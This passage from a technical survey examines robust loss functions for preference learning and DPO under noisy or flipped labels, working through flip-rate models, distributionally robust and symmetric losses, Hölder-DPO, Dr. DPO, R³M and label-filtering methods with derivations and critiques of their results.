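The flip model could thus treat honest disagreement as error. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on pairs of long answers, with no mistakes, and the flip model assigns those pairs a flip rate of 0.2. The fitted preference is then 0.83 instead of the correct 0.70. If the model assigns a rate of zero to short answers, their preferences stay correct. This error inflates margins only for long answers, whereas a single assumed rate inflates all margins by the same rule. It can therefore change the order of answers whose scores depend on shared parameters.

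Wang and colleagues extend their loss to flip rates that vary between comparisons and propose using one global rate at least as high as the highest individual one. They again assume that honest annotators never disagree, and their global rate would make the overshoot on easy, clean comparisons as large as the hardest ones require.

Newer methods estimate the reliability of each label separately. *RE-PO* alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and retraining with those probabilities as weights. *PLC-DPO* (2026) gives each label a probability of being clean, flipped or tied. Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability between 0 and 1 and penalise departures from 1, so labels the model agrees with keep full weight. In their simulation without flips, this raised the error only from 0.162 to 0.178.

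A single label gives only limited evidence of whether it was flipped, however. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true margin m and thought a flip as likely as not would be wrong about whether the label had been flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|m|)). This error probability is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. If only a tenth of all labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a true margin of 1 has a 23% chance of being a flip, and one that contradicts a margin of 3 has a 69% chance. In clean data both chances are zero, but a method that assumes some flips will still treat these labels as possible flips.

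### Preparing for the worst labels

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the assumed flip rate with a set of possible label distributions and trains the model on whichever one gives it the highest loss. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies this to labels alone. Many earlier versions also let the distribution of prompts and answers vary, which made training slow and overcautious.

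Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that the first answer is better. Several annotators' votes can supply it, as can a judge model or the scores of an existing reward model. An imagined adversary may replace q by any q′ with

(q′ − q)²/[q(1 − q)] ≤ ρ,

where ρ sets how much the adversary may change. The loss is linear in q′, so the adversary goes as far as the limit allows, towards the answer that the model scores lower. If m is the margin of the first answer over the second, the result is

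qL(m) + (1 − q)L(−m) + s|m|, with s = √(ρq(1 − q)),

apart from a cap that keeps q′ between 0 and 1. The pull towards the first answer is q − σ(m) − s when m is positive and q − σ(m) + s when it is negative. Kim and colleagues describe the added term as a penalty on overconfidence. It is largest for uncertain preferences, unless ρ is so large that the cap applies.

For q above one half, the fitted probability converges to q − s if q − s is also above one half. Otherwise the margin is exactly zero, because the penalty has a sharp corner at m = 0. At ρ = 0.1, the largest value in the paper's benchmark tests, a preference of 0.7 becomes 0.56, one of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and everything between 0.35 and 0.65 becomes a tie. At ρ = 0.008, the smallest value, only preferences between 0.455 and 0.545 become ties. Label smoothing would have preserved the order of these pairs, so DPO-PRO can lose accuracy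 on close calls even when q is exactly right.

Standard preference data has one binary label per pair, so q is 0 or 1, s is zero, and DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO. By default, it therefore loses no accuracy on clean data relative to DPO but adds no protection against corrupted labels. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first if more protection is needed.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, consider rankings of several answers to one prompt. Their model, Plackett-Luce, extends Bradley-Terry to rankings: it picks the best answer from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other, a limit known as total variation. The robust loss is then

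(1 − ρ) · (loss on the observed ranking) + ρ · (loss on the worst ranking).

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking lists the answers from the model's lowest score to its highest. Sorting the answers by score is therefore enough to find it, with no need to search every possible order, of which there are 3.6 million for ten answers.

With two answers there are only two rankings. If the model agrees with the label, the worst ranking is the reverse of the label, and the loss is (1 − ρ)L(m) + ρL(−m), which is label smoothing with c = ρ. If the model disagrees with the label, the observed ranking is already the worst one, and the loss is the ordinary L(m). Both cases fit into one formula,

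L(m) + ρ · max(m, 0),

with a weight of σ(−m) − ρ for positive margins and σ(−m) for negative ones.

On clean data, the fitted probability for the better answer under this loss converges to (1 − ρ)p if that is above one half, and to a tie otherwise. With ρ = 0.1, 0.7 becomes 0.63, 0.9 becomes 0.81, and any preference weaker than 0.556 becomes a tie, so the model learns no order between the two answers.

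### None of the convex versions resists a bad comparison

A loss can protect against random flips on average and still have a low breakdown point. In the earlier example, where the answer with the higher feature value won 731 of 1,000 comparisons, a single wrongly labelled comparison with a difference of 462 sent the fitted weight to zero under the log loss. Under label smoothing and the unbiased correction, the fitted weight reaches zero at the same difference for every c below one half, because near a margin of zero both methods only rescale the weights that the log loss gives to comparisons.

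Smoothing can make even correct labels harmful. With c = 0.1, a correctly labelled comparison with a difference of 2,000 reduces the weight from 0.78 to below 0.01, because the smoothed loss penalizes its very large margin.

The exact likelihood behaves differently because the loss from each comparison is bounded, at about 2.3 when c = 0.1. Moving the weight to zero would add about 111 to the total loss on the other thousand comparisons, so the bad comparison has almost no effect on the global minimum. The bound also makes the loss non-convex, so training may not find that minimum.

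The total-variation loss with ρ = 0.1 is more fragile than the log loss. One wrongly labelled comparison with a difference of 316 is enough to reduce the weight to zero, because the loss weakens the influence of the 731 comparisons that agree with the model and leaves the wrongly labelled one at full strength.

This follows from the purpose of a worst-case loss. The adversary is trying to raise the loss, and ignoring a badly fitted pair would lower it. A high-breakdown estimator makes the opposite bet, that the observations it fits worst are the ones most likely to be wrong. Worst-case training can therefore keep a model from becoming too confident in labels that might have gone the other way, but it can't make the model disregard a label that is plainly inconsistent with the rest. (Dr. DPO also starts from a worst-case argument, but it ends up down-weighting badly fitted pairs.)

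## What do bounded and redescending losses give up on clean comparisons?

In regression, a bounded loss can ignore very distant observations and stay almost fully efficient, because good data hardly ever contain them. With preference labels, however, if one answer wins 95% of the time, the margin can be estimated as 3 rather than 10 only because 5% of the honest labels favour the other answer. A loss that ignored those labels but still counted the agreements would push the margin up without limit. On clean data, a redescending loss must therefore either ignore confident agreements too, which usually lowers efficiency, or fail to recover the size of the margins.

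### Contradictions and agreements lose weight together

Take a pair on which the model favours one answer by a margin M, and let p = σ(M). Write g(m) for the strength with which a loss pulls the model towards the answer marked as better, so g(m) = −L′(m). For the log loss, g(m) = σ(−m). If the model is right, a clean label agrees with it with probability p and contradicts it with probability 1 − p. The expected loss has its minimum at M only if the two pulls balance:

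p · g(M) = (1 − p) · g(−M), or g(−M)/g(M) = p/(1 − p) = exp(M).

Every Fisher-consistent loss thus has the same ratio between the pull of a contradiction and the pull of an agreement. At a margin of 5 the ratio is 148, as it was for the log loss at the start. The only freedom left is a common factor:

g(m) = w(m) · σ(−m), with w(m) = w(−m).

The weight w may depend on the size of the margin but not on the label. For a redescending loss, w must go to zero at large margins, so confident agreements lose weight at the same rate as confident contradictions.

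The argument assumes a loss with one term per comparison that depends only on the label and the margin, and it requires the balance to hold at every margin. A loss could instead balance only on average over one particular dataset, but that balance would fail once the mix of comparisons changed. Losses whose expected value is lowest at the true probability are called proper, and Reid and Williamson characterise them for two outcomes in *Composite Binary Losses* (2009). *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) shows that strictly proper losses lead to consistent probability estimates under some additional assumptions. For DPO, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives that the margin to recover is log[p/(1 − p)].

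### The cost in efficiency

Suppose a reward model has one parameter θ, and the true margin of a comparison is θx, where x is the difference between the answers on a single feature. Let v = p(1 − p). Each comparison then carries an amount of information vx² about θ, and a loss with weight w has

efficiency = (E[w v x²])² / (E[v x²] · E[w² v x²]).

This equals 1/(1 + C²), where C is the standard deviation of w divided by its mean, with each comparison counted in proportion to its information. It equals 1 only if w is constant over the data. Halving every weight leaves it unchanged, because C depends only on the relative weights of the comparisons.

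The density power divergence, with its tuning value α, is one way to get a bounded loss. Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, apply it to logistic regression, and their estimating equation corresponds to the weight

w = p^α (1 − p) + (1 − p)^α p.

Now take the small model from the discussion of assumed flip rates, with θ = 1, half of the margins at 1 and half at 3. At α = 0.5 the weights are 0.61 and 0.25, and the efficiency is 83%. At α = 1 they are 0.39 and 0.09, and the efficiency is 64%. These figures are close to those for a normal mean, but that is a coincidence. If all the margins were equal, the efficiency would be 100% at any α. (The efficiencies in Ghosh and Basu's tables contradict their own variance formula, which also gives 100% when all margins are near zero.)

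Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, use a related measure, the γ-divergence. Their method maximises the average of

σ((γ + 1)m)^(γ/(γ+1)),

and γ = 0 stands for ordinary logistic regression. They contrast it with methods that model the flips, which always reduce the weight of comparisons with large margins, including correctly labelled ones. Their own method, they write, reduces the weight only of labels that don't match the model's prediction. Their estimating equation does contain a factor with this property, but it multiplies that factor by another one that shrinks quickly for agreements. The product is the log loss's pull times

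w = [p(1 − p)]^γ / [p^(γ+1) + (1 − p)^(γ+1)]^((2γ+1)/(γ+1)),

which is the same for both labels, as it has to be. At γ = 1 the method is the repaired Hellinger loss, 2 − 2√σ(2m), in another form. Hung and colleagues do acknowledge that a large γ is less efficient than maximum likelihood. On a dataset about diabetes, their method generally gave wider confidence intervals than ordinary logistic regression, and they attribute this to the lower efficiency.

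A developer could bound the loss and give up less efficiency by capping the margin at ±4 before putting it into the log loss. For both labels, the weight is then 1 within the cap and 0 beyond it, so the efficiency is the share of the information that comes from comparisons within the cap. In the small model no true margin exceeds 3, so no efficiency is lost. If true margins followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the efficiency would be about 96%. This is the same idea as the wide cutoff in Yohai's MM-estimate, and it works as long as clean data contain little information beyond the cutoff.

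### Why these losses do little against random flips

The table gives the efficiency in the small model on clean labels, and the value the fitted weight converges to when a random 10% of labels are flipped. The true weight is 1.

| Loss | Efficiency, clean labels | Fitted weight, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 100% | 0.64 |
| Log loss, margin capped at ±4 | 100% | 0.64 |
| Density power, α = 0.1 | 99% | 0.64 |
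| Density power, α = 0.5 | 83% | 0.65 |
| Density power, α = 1 | 64% | 0.66 |
| γ-divergence, γ = 0.5 | 79% | 0.66 |
| γ-divergence, γ = 1 | 50% | 0.69 |

The true weight is 1, and giving up half of the efficiency moves the fitted weight from 0.64 to 0.69. No other choice of w would do much better. With the flips, fitting only the comparisons with a true margin of 1 would give a weight of 0.78, and fitting only those with a margin of 3 would give 0.61. Any positive weighting of the two groups gives a value between these. The exact likelihood with the correct flip rate recovered the true weight.

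Hung and colleagues nevertheless found a clear advantage for their method in simulations. They drew 500 observations with eight predictors from the diabetes dataset, generated labels from random weights, and corrupted the labels in four ways, most of which made the flip rate depend on the predictors. They measured accuracy on clean labels. When few labels were wrong, the likelihood that assumes a constant flip rate was the most accurate, and the γ method came close. When many were wrong, the γ method was the most accurate in all four settings. It also beat the density power divergence, even though they had tuned that method's α on clean data, which a developer with only noisy labels could not do.

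The simulated margins help explain this. Hung and colleagues drew each weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, so a typical margin was about 6. At that margin, the less likely label appears in only about 1 in 400 clean cases, so a flipped label does look like an outlier. Preference data with margins of 1 or 2 are much less favourable. The measure of success also matters, because accuracy depends only on the direction of the weights, not their size.

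The same distinction applies to a remark in their paper that a large γ gives a consistent estimate whenever both labels flip at the same rate. This can be true of the weights' direction but not their size. A model that fits each pair separately converges to the shrunken margin at every γ. In one of their simulations, with γ = 2 and flip rates between 5% and 10%, the estimated weights averaged close to the true values, but with unlimited data they would have been at least roughly 15% too small. Logistic weights tend to be too large in small samples, which probably offset the shrinkage.

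### Symmetric losses keep the order and lose the size

A different approach is to give up the size of the margins deliberately. A loss is symmetric if L(m) + L(−m) equals a constant K for every margin. With a flip rate of ε, the expected loss of a comparison becomes

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = (1 − 2ε)L(m) + εK.

When the flip rate ε is below one half, random flips multiply the expected loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the minimum doesn't move and the developer doesn't need to know ε. This also holds for models with shared parameters. The log loss, however, can misorder answers under random flips when each answer has a single score.

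Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a version of DPO called SymPO on this property in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Their main examples are the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), and the ramp loss, which falls linearly from m = −1 to m = 1 and is flat elsewhere. The sigmoid loss redescends because its gradient with respect to m has magnitude σ(m)σ(−m). But this magnitude is the same at M and −M, whereas Fisher consistency requires it to be exp(M) times as large at −M as at M.

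On clean data, the expected symmetric loss for an answer that wins with probability p is

pL(m) + (1 − p)L(−m) = (2p − 1)L(m) + (1 − p)K.

For every p above one half, the minimum is wherever L is lowest. For the sigmoid loss, that is an infinite margin, whether the better answer wins 51% or 99% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses don't recover the size of rewards. They prove that these losses order rewards correctly with unlimited data, and that a reward with the correct order leads to a policy better than the reference model.

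That guarantee covers the direction of the improvement, but β no longer determines where training ends. If the learned order is right everywhere, infinite margins don't reduce average quality, since the policy always picks the better answer. With limited data, some close pairs will be ordered wrongly, and the policy will always pick the worse answer in those pairs, where a calibrated policy would sometimes pick the better one. In practice, training stops long before margins become infinite. Near a margin of zero, the gradients of the sigmoid loss are roughly proportional to those of the log loss, so a short run produces similar margins, and their final size depends on the length of training as well as on the preferences.

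Nishimori and colleagues also extend the result to flip rates that depend on the order in which the two answers are listed. Swapping the answers swaps the label, so they argue that only the average rate matters. This holds only if an answer's position reveals nothing about the answer, a condition that their own motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality, does not meet. Suppose such annotators wrongly give GPT-4 the win in 30% of the cases that GPT-3 should have won. A GPT-3 answer that should win 60% of the time then wins only 42%, and both a symmetric loss and the log loss learn the wrong order.

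### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, look for a version of DPO that redescends. They imagine a flipped label on a pair where the model strongly prefers the other answer, and require the influence of that label to vanish as the model's preference grows. Their method, Hölder-DPO, starts from a family of divergences that includes the density power divergence, which they choose for the final objective. The loss they print for each comparison is

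−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ),

with a default of γ = 2. (This γ plays the role of α above.) It pulls with a strength proportional to σ(m)^γ σ(−m)², which does go to zero when a label strongly contradicts the model.

The formula differs from the density power divergence for two outcomes in one respect. The full divergence contains the term γ[σ(m)^(1+γ) + σ(−m)^(1+γ)], which sums over both possible labels. Fujisawa and colleagues replace an integral with an average over the observed records, and only the recorded label remains. They list this "coarse approximation" among the paper's limitations. Its effect on clean data is easy to calculate from the printed formula, although the paper doesn't do so. For γ below 2, a model that fits pairs separately converges to

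m = m₀/(2 − γ),

where m₀ is the true margin. At γ = 0.5 the margins are a third too small, and at γ = 1.5 they are twice too large.

At γ = 1, the loss is −2σ(m) + σ(m)² = (1 − σ(m))² − 1, which is the Brier score (the squared difference between outcome and predicted probability) minus 1. It is therefore proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Its efficiency in the small model is 64%, the same as that of the density power divergence at α = 1.

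At the default of γ = 2, write s for σ(m), so that σ(−m) = 1 − s. The losses at m and −m add up to

−3[s² + (1 − s)²] + 2[s³ + (1 − s)³] = −3[1 − 2s(1 − s)] + 2[1 − 3s(1 − s)] = −1.

The default is therefore a symmetric loss. It tolerates uniform flips for the reason given above, which may be why it did well in the paper's experiments, which flipped labels at random. On clean data, it drives the margin to infinity for every preference. With the missing term restored, γ = 2 also gives the Brier score, which keeps margins finite but lacks the tolerance of flips.

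The paper's theory also assumes that the clean model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero, or more precisely that the average of σ(m)^γ over them is negligible. This is reasonable when the better answer nearly always wins. But at a true margin of 1 and γ = 2, the average is 0.20 for flipped labels, which is far from negligible next to 0.41 for the others. Fujisawa and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they use the trained model to estimate the share of wrong labels and to identify which labels are wrong.

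### Dr. DPO redescends after all

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". It minimises

−β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a setting separate from the β of DPO and has a default of 1. Wu and colleagues present this as training against a worst case. But the quantity that their imagined opponent maximises is the log-likelihood, so it chooses the reweighting of the data that suits the model best. This is why Dr. DPO trusts well-fitted pairs more, where the worst-case losses described earlier trust them less.

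The pull of a comparison is

σ(m)^(1/β′) σ(−m) / (average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over the dataset).

For a label that strongly contradicts the model, σ(m) goes to zero and the average hardly changes, so the pull vanishes. Fujisawa and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that Dr. DPO doesn't redescend. In their appendix, the gradient correctly has the average over the whole dataset in its denominator, but the influence function that follows has an average over the flipped pairs alone. With a single flipped pair, they therefore divide that pair's weight by itself, get 1, and conclude that Dr. DPO treats it exactly as DPO does. With the average over all the data, which is nearly all clean when the flipped share is tiny, the weight goes to zero. The theorem does hold for DPO, label smoothing and the unbiased correction, whose pulls all stay above zero.

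Batch size matters if a developer computes the average within each batch, because wrong labels then lose weight only relative to other comparisons in the same batch. A batch of one comparison gives −β′ log[σ(m)^(1/β′)] = −log σ(m), which is ordinary DPO with no protection.

At the default β′ = 1, minimising −log of the average σ(m) is the same as minimising the average of σ(−m). Over a full dataset, Dr. DPO therefore has the same minimum as the symmetric sigmoid loss, including the infinite margins on clean data. For β′ above 1, a model that fits pairs separately converges to the finite margin

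m = m₀ · β′/(β′ − 1).

At β′ = 2, where the method is the Hellinger distance applied to single labels, the estimated margin is twice the true margin. At β′ = 10, it is 11% too large.

A developer can correct this inflation by increasing β. The γ method of Hung and colleagues is Dr. DPO with β′ = (γ + 1)/γ and the margin multiplied by γ + 1. The DPO margin is proportional to β, so multiplying β by γ + 1 scales the margin by that factor. For example, setting β′ = 3 and multiplying β by 1.5 gives the γ method with γ = 0.5, which is Fisher consistent for the original β and 79% efficient in the small model. Setting β′ = 2 and doubling β gives 50% efficiency.

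### A redescending loss can still break down

An influence function measures only the effect of a vanishingly small share of bad data, so it can't establish a breakdown point. Fujisawa and colleagues note that their analysis ignores terms of order ε², which may not be small when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, 731 of them won by the answer with the higher feature value, adding one wrong label at a difference of 462 lowered the log loss's fitted weight from 1 to 0. With the Brier score, adding one wrong label moves the minimum near 1 by at most 0.005, and the largest shift occurs at a moderate difference of about 1.75.

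Adding 55 wrongly labelled comparisons, about 5% of the data, each with a difference of 462, moves the global minimum to the wrong side of zero, even though the influence function of the loss redescends. At a weight of 1, each of them still has practically no influence but adds the full loss of 1, for a total of 55. Moving the weight just below zero fits all 55 almost perfectly and raises the loss on the other thousand comparisons by only about 54.

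In the small model with margins of 1 and 3, the breakdown point is the share of such extreme comparisons an adversary must add before the global minimum reaches zero or below, and it can be calculated exactly. It is zero for the log loss. For the density power divergence, it is 2.7% at α = 0.1, 8.8% at α = 0.5 and 11.4% at α = 1. For the γ-divergence, it is 9.4% at γ = 0.5 and 13.7% at γ = 1, so the two families are about equally robust at equal efficiency. Capping the log loss's margin at ±4 raises its breakdown point to 7.1% and keeps 100% efficiency, a much better trade-off than the density power divergence at α = 0.1. The sigmoid loss reaches 25%, but its fitted weight on clean data is infinite.

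All of these figures assume that training finds the global minimum, and it may not. Suppose the thousand comparisons again include a single wrongly labelled one, with a difference of 500. At a weight of zero every margin is zero, so under each loss, how hard a comparison pulls on the weight depends only on the size of its difference, not on whether its label is correct. The good comparisons together pull the weight up with a strength proportional to 462, and the bad one pulls it down with a strength proportional to 500. Small training steps therefore take the weight below zero, where it gets stuck, even though the Brier score has its global minimum near 1. DPO normally starts from this point, because the policy and the reference model are identical at the beginning and all margins are zero. Yohai's MM-estimate avoids the problem by starting from a fit that is already robust, but none of the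 losses for preference data described here comes with such a start.

These losses have no higher breakdown point than the log loss when the corrupted data are ordinary comparisons with reversed labels. If a model fits each question separately, the log loss, the proper losses and the symmetric losses all lead it to rank higher the response that most of the question's labels favor.

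## Can one remove suspect labels first and then train with the ordinary loss?

Yohai's MM-estimate combines a high breakdown point with high efficiency by following a robust first fit with an efficient second one. A developer can try the same approach with preference data by using a robust loss to find the labels that look wrong, deleting them, and training on the rest with the log loss. The final model avoids the inefficiency of the robust loss only if the first stage deletes errors and keeps the correct labels.

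### Deleting a quarter of the HH data

Fujisawa and colleagues tried this on HH, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between answers from an AI assistant. They trained a small language model, Phi-2, on the raw data with Hölder-DPO and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. They then deleted that share of the pairs, choosing those whose labels were least likely under the trained model, and trained new models on the rest. With GPT-4 as the judge, every loss they tested produced a better model when trained on the cleaned data. Plain DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full data. They conclude that simpler losses can align a model more effectively once the data are clean.

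This is good evidence that, for one model and one dataset, a filter followed by an ordinary loss can beat a robust loss alone. It is weaker evidence that the deleted labels were wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues report no run on a random three quarters of the pairs, which would have shown how much of the gain came from deleting those particular pairs. They also fixed the number of passes through the data, so the models trained on the cleaned data took about a quarter fewer training steps. And because nobody knows which HH labels are correct, the experiment can't measure how much the filter would hurt performance on clean data.

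A similar filter had mixed results for Bukharin and colleagues. They trained Llama-2 7B with DPO, kept only the pairs on which the trained model favoured the answer labelled as better by more than a set threshold, and trained a second DPO model on those. On HH dialogues, filtering lowered the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 55.1%. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the win rate from 57.7% to 62.6%. With 800 test prompts, each difference is about twice its standard error, so neither is conclusive. Still, the HH result is in the opposite direction to the one Fujisawa and colleagues found.

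### Honest disagreement looks like contamination

How does Hölder-DPO decide that a quarter of the labels are wrong? Let s be the probability that the trained model gives to a recorded label. With the default γ = 2, the printed estimator simplifies to

estimated share of wrong labels = 1 − (mean of s)(mean of s²)/(mean of s³).

Even if no label is wrong, this is positive unless s is the same for every record. Suppose every pair has a true margin of 1, so that 27% of honest labels favour the weaker answer. If the model has learned the correct margins, s is 0.73 for the majority labels and 0.27 for the rest, and the estimate is 14%. But the default loss pushes margins towards infinity, so s approaches 1 for the majority labels and 0 for the rest, and the estimate approaches 27%, the share of labels that contradict the model. A clean dataset could therefore produce the figure that Fujisawa and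 colleagues found for HH, and the filter would then delete every honest minority label.

The tests with known errors couldn't reveal this problem. For a task about film reviews, Fujisawa and colleagues used a sentiment model to choose the better text, dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, and flipped some of the remaining labels at random. Every label that contradicted the sentiment model was therefore one they had flipped. When they flipped 40% of the labels, the method with γ = 2 estimated that 24% were flipped, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were real flips. With γ = 8, it estimated 44%, and 79% of the flagged pairs were real flips. Detection was nearly perfect on a version of HH in which GPT-4 had rewritten the preferred answers, but a model may only need to recognise GPT-4's style to detect flips in that data.

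The filter can delete labels that are not errors, as two of the pairs removed from the original HH data show. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among another person's belongings, and in the other, a user asks how to snort cocaine. Both answers in each pair comply, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flipped because the other answer is more helpful. But HH also covers harmlessness, and by that standard the annotators chose correctly.

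### The bias from filtering clean data

Deleting comparisons doesn't bias the fit as long as the decision ignores the label. A developer could drop every question about chemistry, or every pair with a margin above 4, and the remaining labels would still follow the Bradley-Terry model. A filter for wrong labels can't ignore the label. Suppose it deletes a share r of the labels that contradict the model on a certain pair, and none of those that agree. The odds in favour of the better answer are then multiplied by 1/(1 − r), and a model that fits the pair separately learns the margin

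M − log(1 − r)

instead of the true margin M. Deleting half of the contradictions adds 0.69 to the margin. Deleting all of them makes it infinite.

The small linear model from the earlier sections, with half of the true margins at 1, half at 3 and a true weight of 1, shows the size of the effect. A first fit with the log loss ranks the labels by probability, the filter deletes the least probable ones, and a second fit uses the rest. With unlimited data, the second fit gives these weights:

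| Share deleted | Clean labels | 10% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1.93 | 1.30 |

On clean data, a filter set to 10% deletes only correct labels: first the 2.4% of records that contradict a margin of 3, then more than half of those that contradict a margin of 1. Deleting a random 10% of 10,000 comparisons would have left the weight at 1 and increased its standard error by 5%, from 0.018 to 0.019, whereas the filter causes a bias of 0.93. More data would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

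When a tenth of the labels are flipped, a filter that deletes a tenth of the records makes the estimated weight too large, because 45% of the labels it deletes are correct. Deleting 5% happens to give nearly the right weight, because the filter inflates the weight about as much as the remaining flips shrink it. A developer cannot find that setting without knowing the true weight, and held-out accuracy is again no help.

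Regression largely avoids this bias, especially with Gervini and Yohai's adaptive rule, which deletes large residuals only when there are more than expected, and then only the excess. The equivalent for preference labels would be to compare the number of contradictions with the number the model predicts. But a flexible model trained on randomly flipped labels has already fitted its probabilities to the flips. If it predicts that an answer wins 86% of the time, 86% of the labels agree, so there is no excess to delete.

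The results of *ROPO*, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering, can depend heavily on the dataset. *PLC-DPO* compares it with DPO trained on the same data, using a reward model as the judge. After training on Nectar-60k, a comparatively clean dataset, ROPO won only 26% of the comparisons with DPO. It won 57% when 20% of the labels had been flipped and 69% when 30% had been flipped. On ORPO-mix-40k, another fairly clean dataset, it was level with DPO before any flips, and on unmodified UltraFeedback it won about 60%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the loss, but it shows that such a method can do much worse than DPO when there is little noise to remove.

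### Discounting a label instead of deleting it

Bukharin and colleagues keep all the data but let the model explain away a suspicious label. Their method, R³M, adds a shift δᵢ to the margin of each comparison and charges a penalty for using it:

−log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|.

An absolute-value penalty of this kind, called an ℓ1 penalty, sets most of the shifts to exactly zero. For a given model, the best shift is

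δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, 0},

so it can be computed directly, at almost no cost. It is positive only if the model gives the recorded label a probability below 1 − λ.

Inserting the best shift into the loss shows what the method does. Above the threshold log(1/λ − 1), the loss is the ordinary log loss. Below it, the loss continues as a straight line with slope −λ. A comparison therefore pulls on the model with weight

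min{σ(−m), λ}.

The same construction with squared errors gives the Huber loss, so R³M is a Huber-type version of the log loss. It limits the weight of a label that contradicts the model but never reduces it to zero. For the summaries, Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.65 to 0.85. At λ = 0.75, the weight of a label at a margin of −5 falls modestly, from 0.993 to 0.75.

The error on clean data is also modest at this setting. Only contradictions lose weight, so large margins come out slightly too large. A model that fits pairs separately learns a margin of 3.25 instead of 3, while margins below 1.1 stay correct. A small λ distorts margins much more. At λ = 0.1, which Bukharin and colleagues selected for several simulated robot tasks, the limit also applies to near-ties, so an answer that wins 51% of the time gets a margin of 2.24 instead of 0.04. Because the loss is convex, a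 single extreme comparison can still ruin the fit. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, one wrong label at a feature difference of 462 sends the weight to zero for every λ below 1, as it does under the log loss.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M recovers the true rewards if the number of corrupted labels, k, grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, n. With K combinations of prompt and answer, and with bounded rewards and corruptions, the squared error is at most a constant times

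(k + K)/n.

If k is no larger than K, the bound shrinks at the same rate as it would with clean data. However, the theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formulas above. At λ = 1 the limit never applies, every shift is zero, and R³M is ordinary maximum likelihood. The guarantee therefore also holds for the unprotected log loss, under the same bounds on the rewards. The bound also goes to zero only if the share of wrong labels does. If a tenth of the labels are always wrong, k/n stays at 0.1 and so the bound stays above zero.

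On the original data, 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons received a positive shift. Bukharin and colleagues take this and R³M's better win rates as a sign that both datasets contain noisy preferences. They also found that Claude 3, used as a judge, agreed less often with the shifted labels. Honest minority choices would produce the same pattern. If all true margins were 3 and λ were 0.75, a correct model would give 4.7% of clean labels a positive shift.

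### Sorting labels into clean, flipped and tied

Deleting a flipped label also discards the information that the opposite answer was better. The method in *PLC-DPO* tries to recover it by treating each label as a mixture of three cases. In each training step, it standardises the margin,

z = (m − running mean)/(running standard deviation),

and computes three scores. A high z counts in favour of a clean label, a low z in favour of a flip, and a z near zero in favour of a tie. The scores become weights that sum to one. The loss is then the weighted average of L(m) for a clean label, L(−m) for a flipped one, and log(1 + exp|m|) for a tie, which pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO, and later the correction is strong only for pairs where one of the three cases clearly dominates.

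Standardising the margins can make the method treat a correct label as reversed just because the pair is harder than average, since close calls normally have small margins. If the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1.5, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label.

The reported weights suggest that this happens often, or that the data contain many natural errors. The average weight on the flipped case was 26.5% when 5% of the labels were deliberately reversed, and 47% when 30% were. In a test with 20% reversed, this weight averaged 0.473 for the reversed labels and 0.197 for the others. The others still received about 62% of the total weight on the flipped case, because they are four times as numerous. *PLC-DPO* cautions that the weights steer training and are not probabilities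 that a label is wrong.

The tie case is meant to catch real ambiguity, which can be checked against MultiPref, a dataset that records how far human annotators agreed. Annotators were unanimous on only 42% of the 10,461 pairs in the comparison. The average tie weight was 0.081 for the unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs with divided opinions and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators considered tied. The average rises with ambiguity, as intended, and with so many pairs the differences are statistically clear. But they are too small for the weight of a single pair to show whether people disagree about it.

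### Choosing how much to leave out

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, decides anew in every training step which labels to leave out. It works with ratings of single answers, reduced to good or bad, instead of pairs. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. Here it matches the recorded labels to the model's predictions, and the cost of matching label rᵢ to the prediction r̂ⱼ is

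‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ),

where z is a numerical representation of the prompt and answer and ℓ is the training loss. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. In partial transport, only a share κ of the total has to be matched. The most expensive labels, which contradict the predictions for similar texts, remain unmatched and have no influence on that step.

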